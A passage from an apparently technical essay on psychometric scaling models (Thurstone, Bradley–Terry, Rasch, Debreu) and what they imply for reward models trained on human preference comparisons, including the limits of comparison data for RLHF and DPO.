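| III | The correlation is zero | $2n-2$ |
| IV | As in Case III, and the spreads differ only moderately | $2n-2$ |
| V | As in Case III, and all spreads are equal | $n-1$ |

Cases I and II need at least five items, which give ten equations for nine unknowns. In Case V, three items already give one more equation than there are unknowns. With the common spread as the unit, the law becomes

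$$
\mu_1-\mu_2=\sqrt2\,x_{12}\approx1.414\,x_{12}
$$

Thurstone recommended Case V only for "rather coarse scaling" and expected Case IV to be more useful. Case V became more common in later practice, and reward models use a logistic version of it.

### What the assumptions mean

For a single rater, Thurstone treated the normal curve as part of the definition of the scale. Nobody can observe the latent scale, so an analyst can stretch and compress it until the impressions of one response follow a normal distribution. With several responses, normality becomes a factual claim, because the same stretching has to make the impressions of all of them normal. Thurstone could therefore write in *A Mental Unit of Measurement* that the normal distribution "is not blindly assumed", since an analyst can try another distribution if it doesn't fit.

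When each rater in a group judges once, the normal curve is an assumption. Thurstone considered it safe unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. A response that some raters rate 5 and others 2 may reflect such a split.

Equal win rates imply equal distances if all items have the same spread, but not necessarily otherwise. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* (Thurstone, 1927) gives an example with three handwriting samples, F, G and H, whose spreads are 1, 1.5 and 2.25. G is 1 unit better than F, and H is 1.5 units better than G. G beats F 71% of the time and H also beats G 71% of the time, although the second distance is 50% larger, because the wider spreads of G and H offset the extra distance. Thurstone thought that equal spreads were plausible for lifted weights, which look alike and differ in only one respect, but unlikely for English compositions.

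Unequal spreads distort the distances between responses more than their order. Response D from the ordered probit example, with a latent mean of 1.5 and a spread of 0.5, had a higher average rating than response E, with a mean of 1.8 and a spread of 2. If raters' impressions of the two are independent, E wins 56% of comparisons, so comparisons rank them correctly by latent mean. But a response with E's mean and D's spread would beat D 66% of the time. Case V would therefore make E's lead over D less than half that of the other response, although the two differ only in how much raters disagree about them.

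Win rates also stay the same under the kind of recoding that makes averages unreliable. Replacing every latent value $q$ with $-e^{-q}$ put D's mean ahead of E's, but it doesn't change E's win rate, because the larger of two impressions stays larger under any transformation that preserves order. The assumptions about noise determine which of these order-preserving versions of the latent scale to use for measuring distances.

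### From the normal curve to Bradley–Terry

The Bradley–Terry model replaces the normal curve with the logistic one:

$$
P(1\text{ beats }2)=\sigma(u_1-u_2)=\frac{e^{u_1}}{e^{u_1}+e^{u_2}}
$$

where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the scale values. As Andrich notes in *Relationships Between the Thurstone and Rasch Approaches to Item Scaling* (1978), the probabilities from the two curves differ by less than 0.01 everywhere once the unit is adjusted. The logistic curve is easier to work with because the logarithm of the odds that response 1 wins is simply $u_1-u_2$. A reward model computes $u$ with a network, and the comparison loss is the negative logarithm of this probability.

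Varying impressions also produce the logistic curve exactly if they are independent and instead follow Gumbel distributions, which are skewed bell curves, with the same spread. The difference between two impressions then has a logistic distribution, so each item wins with the Bradley–Terry probability.

Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry proposed the model in 1952 without referring to impressions. Ernst Zermelo had already studied it in the 1920s to evaluate tournament results. Elo ratings in chess use the same formula in a different unit, so a player who is expected to score 75% against another has a rating about 191 points higher.

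In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the formula from an assumption about choices. Luce's *choice axiom* implies that the ratio between the probabilities of choosing two options stays the same whatever other options are available. Suppose people who see A, B and C together choose them in the ratio 9 to 3 to 1. If C is withdrawn, they must choose between A and B in the ratio 9 to 3, so A wins 75% of the time. If $v$ stands for an option's share when all the options are available, the general result is

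$$
P(A\text{ beats }B)=\frac{v_A}{v_A+v_B}
$$

which is the Bradley–Terry formula with $v=e^u$, apart from an arbitrary unit for $v$. This route avoids assumptions about hidden impressions but makes a strong claim about behaviour. If someone adds a near-copy of B to the menu, it will probably attract people who would otherwise have chosen B and few who would have chosen A, which changes the ratio between A and B.

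### Distances that have to add up

Suppose raters prefer A to B and B to C in 75% of comparisons each. Under Case V, each win rate gives $x=0.674$ and a distance of 0.95 spreads. The distance from C to A is the sum, 1.91 spreads, so A should beat C about 91% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the odds multiply, so 3 to 1 for A over B and 3 to 1 for B over C give 9 to 1 for A over C, or 90%.

Raters compare A with C separately, so the third win rate can differ from this value. They might prefer A to C only 75% of the time, or even prefer C. No placement of the three responses on a line could then reproduce all three win rates under either model.

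Averages of ratings offer no such test. If three responses have mean ratings of 4.5, 3.8 and 3.0, the differences of 0.7 and 0.8 must add up to 1.5, the difference between the first and third. They would add up even if the raters had chosen categories at random. To get a testable prediction about ratings, a developer has to fit a model to them, such as an ordered probit or Rasch model.

Thurstone (1929), in *The Measurement of Psychological Value*, called this requirement the *additive criterion* and refused to call anything a measurement unless the criterion held for all pairs, within the margin of error. *A Tribute to L. L. Thurstone* points out that the number of checks grows quickly. Ten responses form 120 sets of three, and twenty form 1,140. Many of these sets overlap, but the equations still outnumber the unknowns by 36 with ten responses and by 171 with twenty.

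Passing the test is informative only with enough comparisons. In Thurstone's handwriting example, the spreads violate Case V badly. Given the two win rates of 71%, Case V would predict that H beats F 86.6% of the time, but the actual rate would be 84.5%. Raters would have to compare H with F about 1,000 times before this gap reached two standard errors. Win rates can therefore seem to add up even when the distances are wrong by half.

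The test also distinguishes poorly between curves unless the responses are far apart. The next table extends the example to a longer chain, in which each response beats the next 75% of the time. The last column replaces the normal distribution of impressions with a rectangular one, in which all impressions within a fixed range are equally likely. Thurstone suggested the rectangular distribution as an alternative that data would rule out.

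| Steps apart | Normal (Case V) | Logistic (Bradley–Terry) | Rectangular |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75.0% | 75.0% | 75.0% |
| 2 | 91.1% | 90.0% | 91.4% |
| 3 | 97.8% | 96.4% | 99.3% |
| 4 | 99.7% | 98.8% | 100% |

Researchers would need well over 2,000 comparisons of A with C to distinguish 91.1% from 90.0%, even if they knew the other win rates exactly. But the choice of curve matters for large distances. A response that wins 98.8% of comparisons is four steps ahead under Bradley–Terry and 3.3 steps ahead under Case V. Reinforcement learning with a KL penalty uses the sizes of the rewards, so these two results lead to different policies.

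Observed win rates rarely fit a single scale exactly, so analysts choose the scale values that make the observed choices most probable. Suppose raters compare each pair 100 times, and A beats B 75 times, B beats C 75 times, but A beats C only 80 times. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry values place A 0.86 above B and C 0.86 below B. These values imply win rates of 70%, 70% and 85%, each about five percentage points from the observed rate. If the model were true, deviations at least this large would arise by chance about one time in twenty.

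Very high win rates contribute little to such a fit. With 100 comparisons per pair, the distance implied by a 99% win rate is about three times as uncertain as that implied by 55%, because one more loss changes the distance much more at 99%. Thurstone therefore gave extreme proportions less weight. If one response wins every comparison, the data put no upper limit on the distance, just as a response that receives only 5s has no finite Rasch estimate.

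A failed test doesn't show which assumption is wrong. The spreads may differ, or the responses may differ in more than one respect. For example, raters might prefer A to B for its accuracy, B to C for its clarity and C to A for its brevity. Additive distances show that one number per item is enough to reproduce the choices. They don't demonstrate that the items lie on a single dimension, as Thurstone thought they did, because raters who trade accuracy against brevity at a fixed rate would also produce them.

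Thurstone's model allows for occasional circles in one rater's choices, such as preferring A to B, B to C and C to A, because it assumes that each comparison evokes new impressions. Some later versions assume that a person has one fixed impression of each item, which would make circles impossible. Maydeu-Olivares and Brown's *Item response modeling of paired comparison and ranking data* adds a separate random error to each comparison to allow for them. If a person's values for two items are 3 and 2, an error of more than 1 in favour of the second item reverses the choice.

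Developers can rarely apply the additive criterion to their training data. HelpSteer2, for example, has two responses to each prompt, so raters never compared three responses with each other. Developers can't detect a failure from a trained model's rewards either, because a network that gives each response one number always produces differences that satisfy the criterion. They would have to collect extra comparisons among three or more responses to the same prompt and check whether the model predicts the win rates.

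### How comparison removes a rater's severity

A second advantage of comparisons over averages is that the rater's mood matters less. Someone who looks at two handwriting samples in a generous mood will get a better impression of both. Thurstone recognized that this would make the impressions positively correlated, but for most purposes he assumed the correlation was zero.

Andrich gives the mood its own parameter. If $\alpha_j$ is the severity of rater $j$, then the rater's impressions of two responses are

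$$
D_{1j}=\mu_1-\alpha_j+\varepsilon_{1j},\qquad D_{2j}=\mu_2-\alpha_j+\varepsilon_{2j}
$$

where the $\varepsilon$ terms are independent random errors. The rater's choice depends on $D_{1j}-D_{2j}=\mu_1-\mu_2+\varepsilon_{1j}-\varepsilon_{2j}$, which doesn't contain $\alpha_j$. A strict rater and a lenient one have the same probability of preferring response 1.

Thurstone's general formula gives the same result. Let the random errors have variance $s^2$ and let severity have variance $t^2$ across raters. Each impression then has variance $s^2+t^2$, and the shared severity gives the two impressions a covariance of $t^2$. The variance of their difference is $2(s^2+t^2)-2t^2=2s^2$, the same as if all raters were equally severe. Andrich suggests that this helps explain why Thurstone's assumption of zero correlation worked so well. Because severity cancels, we also don't have to assume anything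 about how it varies among raters.

With ratings, two equally good responses can score more than a category apart if lenient raters judge one and strict raters judge the other. Paired comparison prevents this because the same person judges both responses. According to Maydeu-Olivares and Brown, comparisons can also greatly reduce the effects of other habits that influence all of a person's ratings in a similar way, such as a preference for the extreme categories.

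A rater's bias cancels out only if it affects both responses equally. If a rater likes short answers, that preference raises their impression of the shorter response and remains in the difference. Andrich distinguishes severity from such particular tastes, which he considers less likely when people judge test items. The psychometrician R. Darrell Bock analysed these tastes in 1958. They are much more likely when people judge answers that differ in length, tone and format.

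### Why Rasch's model gives the same equation

In the Rasch model, a person answers yes or no to one item at a time, without comparing items. People sometimes mistakenly describe it as a model of paired comparisons because its formula looks like the Bradley–Terry formula. Connecting the two models requires a further step, which Andrich sets out.

Suppose a person with ability $\theta$ answers two items with difficulties $\delta_1$ and $\delta_2$. If the answers are independent given these parameters, the probabilities of the two mixed results are

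$$
P(\text{yes, no})=\frac{e^{\theta-\delta_1}}{G_1G_2},\qquad P(\text{no, yes})=\frac{e^{\theta-\delta_2}}{G_1G_2},\qquad G_i=1+e^{\theta-\delta_i}
$$

If the person gives the same answer to both items, the answers reveal nothing about which item is harder. So consider only people who answer differently. Among them, the probability that the yes belongs to item 1 is the first expression divided by the sum of both. The factors $G_1G_2$ and $e^{\theta}$ cancel, which leaves

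$$
P(\text{yes, no}\mid\text{one yes})=\frac{e^{-\delta_1}}{e^{-\delta_1}+e^{-\delta_2}}=\sigma(\delta_2-\delta_1)
$$

This is the Bradley–Terry equation, with the easiness of an item, $-\delta$, as its scale value. The person's ability has dropped out.

For ratings of text, raters replace the persons and responses replace the items. Suppose raters judge each response separately and accept it with probability $\sigma(\text{quality}-\text{severity})$. Response 1 has a quality of 1 and response 2 has a quality of 0.

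| | Lenient rater (severity −1) | Strict rater (severity 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts response 1 | 88% | 50% |
| Accepts response 2 | 73% | 27% |
| Accepts only response 1 | 24% | 37% |
| Accepts only response 2 | 9% | 13% |
| Response 1's share of the last two rows | 73% | 73% |

The two raters accept responses at very different rates, but when either accepts exactly one of the two responses, it is response 1 in 73% of cases. In Andrich's terms, a comparison removes the rater's severity experimentally and Rasch's method removes it statistically. However, the statistical method gets no information about the order of the two responses when a rater accepts or rejects both, as the lenient rater does 68% of the time.

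The cancelling of severity is a form of the invariance that Rasch required, as Engelhard explains in *Thorndike, Thurstone, and Rasch*. Andrich warns that real data may lack this property even when the model has it. It is a hypothesis that different groups of people produce the same relative scale values. Two random halves of one group are a poor test of it, because they should agree under any model. Groups that differ systematically provide a better test. For example, a developer could compare a scale fitted to specialists' choices with one fitted to ordinary users' choices.

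A 1978 study by Howard Wainer, D. T. Fairbank and R. L. Hough allowed a direct comparison of the two methods. People from four communities responded to items about events that require a change in one's life. The researchers found 51 items that fitted the Rasch model in every community and had equivalent relative scale values. They then gave five of these items to two groups of students as paired comparisons. Andrich reports that, for both groups, the scale values from the comparisons matched those from the direct responses once the zero point and unit were adjusted.

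The agreement is encouraging, but the test was easy. The researchers had already selected items that behaved alike across groups, and adjusting the zero point and unit leaves only three degrees of freedom among the five values. Even in theory, the unit has to be adjusted, because a comparison contains the noise of two impressions and a direct response contains the noise of one. The same difference in quality is therefore smaller relative to the noise in a comparison, by a factor of $\sqrt2$ if the errors are normal and equal in size.

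Jansen (1984), in *Relationships between the Thurstone, Coombs, and Rasch approaches to item scaling*, objects that the equivalence between Thurstone's and Rasch's models depends on an unstated assumption about the raters. Jansen thinks this assumption is too restrictive to hold often in practice and inconsistent with the psychological reasoning behind the equivalence. The objection starts from the fact that a rater who accepts a response places it above their own standard, whereas a rater who compares two responses places one above the other without using a standard. Jansen concludes that Thurstone's model is not the paired-comparison version of Rasch's model that would be independent of the sample of raters, and tentatively proposes a different one.

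This objection does not affect Andrich's algebra, since the conditional probability follows from the Rasch model whatever the raters are like. But raters who have to choose between two responses may not behave like those who happen to accept only one of them. A forced choice also includes raters who would have accepted both responses or neither. A developer combining acceptances and comparisons in one scale should therefore check that the two kinds of data agree, as Wainer, Fairbank and Hough did.

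### When the distances form an interval scale

Both Case V and Bradley–Terry assume a particular curve, so their equal units arguably come from the curve rather than from the raters. In 1958 the economist Gérard Debreu showed that choice probabilities can determine an interval scale without any assumption about the shape of the curve. Davidson and Marschak (1958) describe Debreu's result and a related one of their own in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*.

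Let $P(a,b)$ be the probability that a person chooses $a$ over $b$. The aim is to find a scale $u$ such that

$$
P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)\quad\text{exactly when}\quad u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)
$$

On such a scale, a larger distance always means a higher win rate, and equal win rates mean equal distances. Debreu gave three conditions under which it exists:

- **No gaps.** If some option beats $a$ with a probability above $q$ and another does so with a probability below $q$, then some option beats $a$ with a probability of exactly $q$.
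- **The quadruple condition.** If $P(a,b)\ge P(c,d)$, then $P(a,c)\ge P(b,d)$.
- **Continuity.** $P(a,c)$ depends continuously on $P(a,b)$ and $P(b,c)$, without sudden jumps.

The quadruple condition is the main requirement for such a scale. If raters choose $a$ over $b$ at least as often as $c$ over $d$, then $u(a)-u(b)\ge u(c)-u(d)$. Rearranging gives $u(a)-u(c)\ge u(b)-u(d)$, so they must also choose $a$ over $c$ at least as often as $b$ over $d$. Suppose raters choose $a$ over $b$ 70% of the time and $c$ over $d$ 60% of the time. If they choose $a$ over $c$ only 55% of the time but $b$ over $d$ 65% of the time, no scale of this kind exists, whatever increasing curve an analyst uses to convert scale differences into choice rates.

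When the conditions hold, the scale is unique except for its zero point and unit, which makes it an interval scale in Stevens's sense. Von Neumann and Morgenstern obtained such a scale from choices between gambles. Here ordinary choices are enough, provided people are somewhat inconsistent in making them. The scale measures how reliably people choose one option over another, which may not match how much better that option is.

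The result also requires every probability to lie strictly between 0 and 1. Davidson and Marschak give the example of someone who always prefers six cents to five and always prefers thousands of dollars to nothing. Both probabilities are 1, so the definition would make the two differences equal, which is absurd. The theorem covers the whole set of options, so leaving such pairs out of an experiment doesn't solve the problem. Davidson and Marschak considered restricting the definition to pairs that people don't always decide the same way, but hadn't worked out the conditions this would need.

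A simpler test for three options is called *strong stochastic transitivity*. If people choose A over B and B over C at least half the time, they must choose A over C at least as often as the higher of those two rates. In the example with two win rates of 75%, A therefore has to beat C at least 75% of the time. A win rate of 80% would pass this test but contradict the 90% that Bradley–Terry predicts. One could then keep the single scale and reject only the logistic curve.

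*Additive conjoint measurement*, which Luce and the statistician John Tukey introduced in 1964, leads to a similar conclusion from a different kind of data. It applies when two factors jointly determine an outcome, as a response's quality and a rater's severity might determine the chance of acceptance. Researchers need only the order of the outcomes. If that order meets certain conditions, both factors can be placed on interval scales whose values, added together, reproduce the order.

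One condition is that the better of two responses must be better with every rater. Another, *double cancellation*, involves three responses and three raters, X, Y and Z. Suppose response 2 has at least as good a chance with X as response 1 has with Y, and response 3 has at least as good a chance with Y as response 2 has with Z. Then response 3 must have at least as good a chance with X as response 1 has with Z, because adding the first two inequalities cancels response 2 and rater Y. The theory also assumes that there are no gaps in either factor and that no difference is infinitely larger than another.

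*Additivity in Psychological Measurement* (Wright, 1985) lists several psychometricians who recognised this structure in Rasch's model, including H. E. Brogden in 1977. The chance of a yes rises with $\theta-\delta$, so the chances and the differences have the same order, and the conditions on order follow. The same is true of the Bradley–Terry model.

Wright uses the model to explain what adding an amount of ability could mean, since nobody can lay two abilities end to end like rods. If person A is one unit more able than person B, then B has the same chance on an item one unit easier as A has on the original item. This works only if the curve is equally steep for every item, because otherwise the necessary adjustment changes from item to item. Unequal spreads cause the same problem in Thurstone's law.

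The conditions of conjoint measurement apply to exact orders, but researchers have only proportions from limited samples. In *The Rasch Model as Additive Conjoint Measurement*, Perline, Wright and Wainer consider it an advantage that Rasch's model includes chance from the beginning, and they analyse two datasets with both methods. The distances are additive only if the data fit the model, which Wright asks researchers to check first.

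With few responses, the order of the win rates also only loosely constrains the distances between responses. Suppose A beats C 90% of the time, A beats B 80% of the time and B beats C 70% of the time. With A at 1 and C at 0, the order of these rates implies only that B lies between 0 and 0.5. Both the normal and the logistic curve put B at about 0.38, but this precision comes from the curve. When raters compare only two responses to a prompt, the order of the win rates shows which one is ahead but not by how much. A reward model can then learn the distance only from the assumed curve and from what it has learned about similar responses to other prompts.

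## Whether choice frequencies measure how much better a response is

The Thurstone and Bradley–Terry models measure the distance between two responses in units of the noise in raters' choices. A large distance means that raters nearly always choose the same response, which can happen even when that response is only slightly better.

Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, illustrate the difference with two pairs of responses. In one, the responses are identical except that one contains an obvious spelling error. In the other, one response gives accurate health information and the other gives dangerously wrong advice. Raters would choose the better response nearly every time in both cases. If it wins 99% of comparisons, the Bradley–Terry model assigns the two responses in each pair rewards that differ by 4.6. With a $\beta$ of 1, reinforcement learning then multiplies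 the ratio of the better response's probability to the worse one's by 99 in both pairs.

Choice frequencies can also put the two improvements in the wrong order. If the medical error is subtle and the raters aren't doctors, they may choose the correct answer only 55% of the time. The distance is then 0.2, less than a twentieth of the distance for the spelling error.

Let $g$ be the *preference strength*, meaning how much better one response is than the other, and let $s$ be the amount of noise in judgements of that pair. A logistic model of the choice is

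$$
P(\text{better response wins})=\sigma\!\left(\frac{g}{s}\right)
$$

Fitting the Bradley–Terry model to the win rate gives a distance of $g/s$, where $g$ is the strength of the preference and $s$ is the noise. If the spelling correction has a strength of 0.1 and a noise of 0.02, and the medical correction has a strength of 10 and a noise of 2, both distances are 5 and both win rates are 99.3%. Distances are proportional to preference strength only if $s$ is the same for every pair, and choices alone can't separate $s$ from $g$. When the noise differs between prompts, the rewards lack the common unit that a KL penalty requires.

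### Michell's puzzle

The psychologist Joel Michell raised a related problem about Rasch models in *Item Response Models, Pathological Science and the Shape of Error* (2004). If a person's answers depended only on ability, without any random error, a correct answer would show only that the person's ability is at least as high as the item's difficulty. Michell argues that psychometricians therefore derive "what they want most (measures) from what they know least", because everything beyond this order comes from the assumed distribution of the errors.

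Comparisons raise the same puzzle, because the Bradley–Terry distance between two responses depends on how noisy the raters are. If A beats B 75% of the time, the distance is 1.10. If the raters become more careful and the noise halves, A wins 90% of the time and the distance doubles to 2.20, although neither response has changed. As the noise approaches zero, the distance grows without limit, and perfectly consistent raters would reveal only which response is better. Psychometricians call the Rasch-model version of this result the *Rasch paradox*, because removing error normally improves a measurement but here turns an interval scale into an ordinal one.

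Developers partly control the amount of noise. For example, clearer instructions and quality checks raised the agreement between HelpSteer2's raters. If such changes reduce the noise equally for all pairs, a developer can compensate by raising $\beta$. But if they improve raters' consistency more for arithmetic than for poetry, they also change the size of reward differences on arithmetic prompts relative to those on poetry prompts.

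Borsboom and Mellenbergh (2004) defend the Rasch model in *Why Psychometrics is not Pathological*, arguing that error is unavoidable. In a test without error, anyone who solved a hard item would also solve every easier one, and few if any psychological tests meet this condition. A realistic model therefore has to include chance, and the Rasch model does so while keeping the additive structure of conjoint measurement. They also argue that researchers routinely test such models and reject those that fit badly. They concede that these tests can't isolate the hypothesis that ability is a quantity, because the same tests also cover the shape of the curve and the assumption that answers depend on a single attribute. They consider this normal, since scientists never test a hypothesis in isolation.

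Michell replies that a good fit is weak evidence, because people's answers can fit the model even when the attribute has only an order. In 1994, Michell wrote attitude statements with a purely ordinal structure, and people's answers to them fitted a related error-free model almost perfectly. Tests of double cancellation and similar conditions can distinguish a quantity from a mere order, but the textbooks Michell examined never mention that a model may fit poorly because the attribute is not quantitative.

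*Measurement and Mind* simulates the problem by taking error-free answers from 1,000 simulated people to ten items and mixing in random answers in steps of 5%. The data failed a standard test of fit with up to about 35% random answers and passed it with about 65% or more, even though the scores were becoming less reliable. This is a good reason not to treat a passed test as proof of an interval scale. But pure coin tosses satisfy the Rasch model exactly, with every person equally able and every item equally difficult, so the test has less to detect as randomness increases. The simulation doesn't show that noise creates a false scale in data that remain reliable.

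Other replies reject the paradox itself. Sijtsma and Emons (2013) argue in *Separating models, ideas, and data to avoid a paradox* that it comes from confusing the formal model, ideas about how people answer, and real data. Michell (2014) maintains in *The Rasch paradox, conjoint measurement, and psychometrics* that the paradox is genuine. John Linacre, who introduced the many-facet model, replies in *Rasch Forum Exchange about "Quantitative Attributes"* (Ward and Linacre, 2013) that quantities never exist naturally. He says that people construct them by a rule, as they did with the metre, and that Rasch's rule starts from ordinal comparisons. According to *The Rasch model and conjoint measurement theory from the perspective of psychometrics* (2008), fitting a Rasch model doesn't automatically produce such a quantity, though it might in principle, depending on what counts as an observed relation.

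For comparisons, Debreu's conditions are a more direct way to answer Michell's question of whether the scale has meaningful distances. If win rates satisfy the conditions, the win rates determine an interval scale whatever the shape of the errors. But the conditions don't settle what the distances measure, which is the problem in the spelling example. On a perfect interval scale of how reliably raters distinguish responses, the spelling correction would still be level with the medical one. Linacre's reply has the same limit, since a rule for constructing a quantity isn't a reason to maximise it.

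### One judgement per pair

Both problems would remain even if developers knew every win rate exactly, and they usually don't know any. Sun, Shen and Ton (2024), in *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling*, contrast reward modelling with Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from different language models. The Arena ranked 130 models using more than 1.7 million comparisons, so each model took part in over 26,000 on average. In a typical reward dataset, raters compare each response with one other response, once. A dataset of 10,000 responses then has 5,000 comparisons, but estimating a separate score for each response would take on the order of $N\log N$ comparisons, or roughly 92,000.

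A single judgement doesn't determine a distance. The comparison loss keeps falling as the gap $d$ between the two rewards grows, so the best-fitting gap is infinite. Something else has to stop it. Suppose a developer adds a penalty on large gaps and minimises

$$
-\log\sigma(d)+\frac{\lambda}{2}d^2
$$

for one pair that a rater judged once. The best gap is 1.6 with a $\lambda$ of 0.1, 3.4 with 0.01 and 5.2 with 0.001. The rater's choice is the same in all three cases, so the distance comes from the penalty. Stopping training early has a similar effect in practice.

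The other restraint is that one network has to score all the responses. Suppose that in 1,000 pairs, one response contains a factual error and the other doesn't, and raters choose the correct response in 900. A model whose only input is the presence of an error will score the two responses in every such pair 2.2 apart, whether the error is the date of a film or the dose of a drug. A network with richer inputs can treat these errors differently, but it learns their relative importance from how often raters choose the correct response for each kind of error.

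A network can learn the win rate of a group of similar pairs even if each pair is judged only once. Whitfill and Slocum argue that one judgement per pair makes it impossible to recover the win rate, which is true for an isolated pair. Sun and colleagues prove that, with enough comparisons and a sufficiently smooth reward function, a network's reward differences converge to the true ones. The proof assumes that each response has a fixed value, that each rater adds a personal bias to it, and that the difference between the biases has the same logistic distribution for every pair, so $s$ in the notation above is constant.

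Even under these assumptions, distances are hard to estimate when win rates are very high. For example, estimated win rates of 98.5% and 99.5% correspond to distances of 4.2 and 5.3. Sun and colleagues therefore recommend comparing responses that are fairly close in quality. The spelling and medical examples both have very high win rates, where distance estimates are worst.

The problem is worse in *direct preference optimization* (DPO), a common method that fits the policy to comparisons without a separate reward model. DPO rearranges the formula for the optimal policy to treat $\beta\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$ as the reward of response $y$. Sun and colleagues cite Azar and colleagues (2023), who warn that DPO can overfit when one response wins every sampled comparison. The loss then keeps falling as the rejected response's probability approaches zero, whatever the value of $\beta$.

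Sun and colleagues argue that a reward model only has to rank responses correctly, without measuring the precise distances between them. They propose a simpler method that needs no pairs. It trains a classifier to predict whether a response, seen alone, won or lost its comparison, and uses the predicted log-odds of winning as the reward. These log-odds depend on the other responses in the dataset, so their spacing can differ from that of a Bradley–Terry model even when the order is the same. The difference in spacing is harmless in best-of-n sampling but not under a KL penalty.

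### Choices that don't fit one scale

Sometimes no set of rewards can reproduce raters' choices. Suppose they prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, each in 60% of comparisons. The best-fitting Bradley–Terry model gives all three the same reward, so it predicts 50% for every pair instead of 60%.

The highest reward can also go to a response that loses most of its comparisons with another. Suppose A beats B 55% of the time and C 60% of the time, while B beats C 95% of the time. A wins most comparisons with each of the others, but if each pair is compared equally often, the fitted rewards are 1.06 for A, 1.43 for B and 0 for C. B comes first because of its large margin over C, and the model wrongly predicts that B beats A 59% of the time. Sun and colleagues cite Munos and colleagues (2023) for the general point that maximising a score of this kind can differ from producing the responses people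 prefer.

Researchers know little about how common such patterns are in judgements of text, because reward datasets rarely contain the comparisons needed to find them. There is more evidence that noise varies. Cong and colleagues' results for news summaries suggest that the same raters are noisier about some qualities than others, although the raters scored the summaries rather than comparing them.

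Whitfill and Slocum also examine the amounts raters said they would pay for better responses, and interpret them as violating the Bradley–Terry model because they cluster more tightly around the centre than a logistic distribution and have fewer extreme values. This is weak evidence, because the analysis pooled amounts for thousands of different pairs. The model assumes a logistic distribution for repeated judgements of one pair and allows preference strengths to have any distribution across pairs.

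*Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) derives Bradley–Terry as a special case of a wider class of models in which the reward is uncertain. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes Bradley–Terry as "a local approximation to a complex feedback process". On this view, a developer might trust reward differences between similar responses more than those between very different ones.

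### What order alone cannot determine

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training algorithm can always find the best language model from error-free comparisons alone. Their proof uses two language models that differ on only two prompts. Model 1 gives the better response to a medical question, and model 2 gives the better response to a request for a poem. One developer cares more about the medical question and another cares more about the poem, but they agree on which response to each prompt is better. Their comparison data are therefore identical, however many comparisons of this kind they collect. Any algorithm will choose the same model for both developers, and that choice will be wrong for one of them.

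The theorem matters only when training has to sacrifice one prompt for another. If a policy could give the better response to both prompts, knowing which response is better would be enough. To show that such trade-offs occur, Whitfill and Slocum tracked 100 held-out pairs during a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the pairs ended with a higher loss than they started with. Training had made the rejected response in these pairs more likely relative to the chosen one, though the policy's own responses to those prompts didn't necessarily get worse.

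In *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025) ask how much an algorithm can lose by using only comparisons. They treat a language model as a fixed set of strategies for answering, plus a rule that assigns queries to strategies. Training changes only the rule. Since there are far more possible queries than strategies, the model has to handle many queries alike. The next table gives the value of each answer in an example like theirs, with three queries that the model can't distinguish.

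| Strategy | Query 1 | Query 2 | Query 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Careful | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 |
| Specialised | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1.0 |

The careful strategy has the highest total, although it isn't the best on any single query. The direct strategy beats each of the others on two queries out of three. Standard RLHF is equivalent here to a *Borda count*, which scores a strategy by how many others it beats on each query, so it selects the direct strategy. If the careful strategy were worth only 0.1 on query 3, its total would be 1.9 and the direct strategy would be the right choice, but every comparison would have the same result, so comparisons can't distinguish the two situations.

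Their main theorem covers any pretrained model of this kind and any algorithm that learns only from comparisons. For some assignment of values to answers, the best policy that training could have reached is better than the algorithm's policy by a factor of at least a constant times $\sqrt m$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. With 100 strategies, this lower bound is 10 times the constant. The result holds even if comparisons are unlimited and error-free and raters can judge new responses throughout training.

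This result is a worst case, because the proof tailors the values to the algorithm, so it doesn't show how much a typical training run loses. It also depends on the model being unable to distinguish queries, since a model that recognised every query could use the winning strategy for each.

Zhao and colleagues suggest reasoning as a practical example. Models that solve hard problems often backtrack, or stop to question an earlier step, which helps on some problems and wastes time on others. The team chose two correct answers to each of 50 mathematics and reasoning questions, one with backtracking and one without, and asked Gemini 2.0 Pro to act as the rater. It preferred the answer without backtracking in a substantial majority of cases. The experiment shows that such a judge favours brevity when both answers are right, but it excludes cases in which backtracking prevents an error. Comparisons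 that included wrong answers might still favour backtracking overall.

### When noise reveals preference strength

Both theorems assume raters who make no errors, so they don't rule out learning preference strength from inconsistent choices. If the Bradley–Terry model holds and its rewards are the values the developer wants to maximise, the differences in value can be calculated from win rates. Earlier theoretical work showed that RLHF can find an optimal policy under similar assumptions.

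Zhao and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this works in practice. Noise may not be a consistent sign of preference strength. Even if it is, a developer has to know exactly how the two are related. And under some relationships, the developer still can't learn enough from choices. In their example of this last problem, response 1 wins with probability $v_1/(v_1+v_2)$ (Luce's formula), where $v_1$ and $v_2$ are the values that the developer wants to maximise. The better response then wins 67% of the time whether the values are 0.01 and 0.02 or 0.5 and 1, although the difference is 50 times as large in the second case. With this kind of noise, the worst-case factor is at least of the order of $m$ instead of $\sqrt m$, because the theorem behind this bound also lets the total value at stake differ between queries.

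Luce's formula is the Bradley–Terry model with $v=e^u$, so the two fit any set of win rates equally well. Equal win rates correspond to equal differences in $u$ and equal ratios of $v$. The developer therefore needs a reason from outside the comparison data to maximise one rather than the other.

Noise in raters' choices is still informative when responses differ in the same kind of way. Sun and colleagues assume that raters make more mistakes when two responses are closer in value. This is plausible for summaries that differ only in their number of factual errors, for example, because raters will notice five errors more reliably than one. If the noise is similar throughout, the fitted distance between responses increases in proportion to preference strength. The assumption becomes doubtful when a developer uses the same scale to compare factual errors with spelling errors, because some errors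 are easy to see for reasons unrelated to their importance. Some inconsistency also comes from raters wanting different things, and a win rate then partly measures how many people hold each view.

Zhao and colleagues describe two ways around their theorem. One is to tell raters to declare a tie unless one response is significantly better. Obvious but trivial improvements would then stop counting as wins, but the method works only where a coarse idea of success is enough. The other is to collect a few judgements of how strongly raters prefer one response, alongside the comparisons. A known result about voting rules implies that a number of such judgements proportional to $\log^2 m$ can keep the worst-case factor below a constant, assuming raters can report preference strength accurately.

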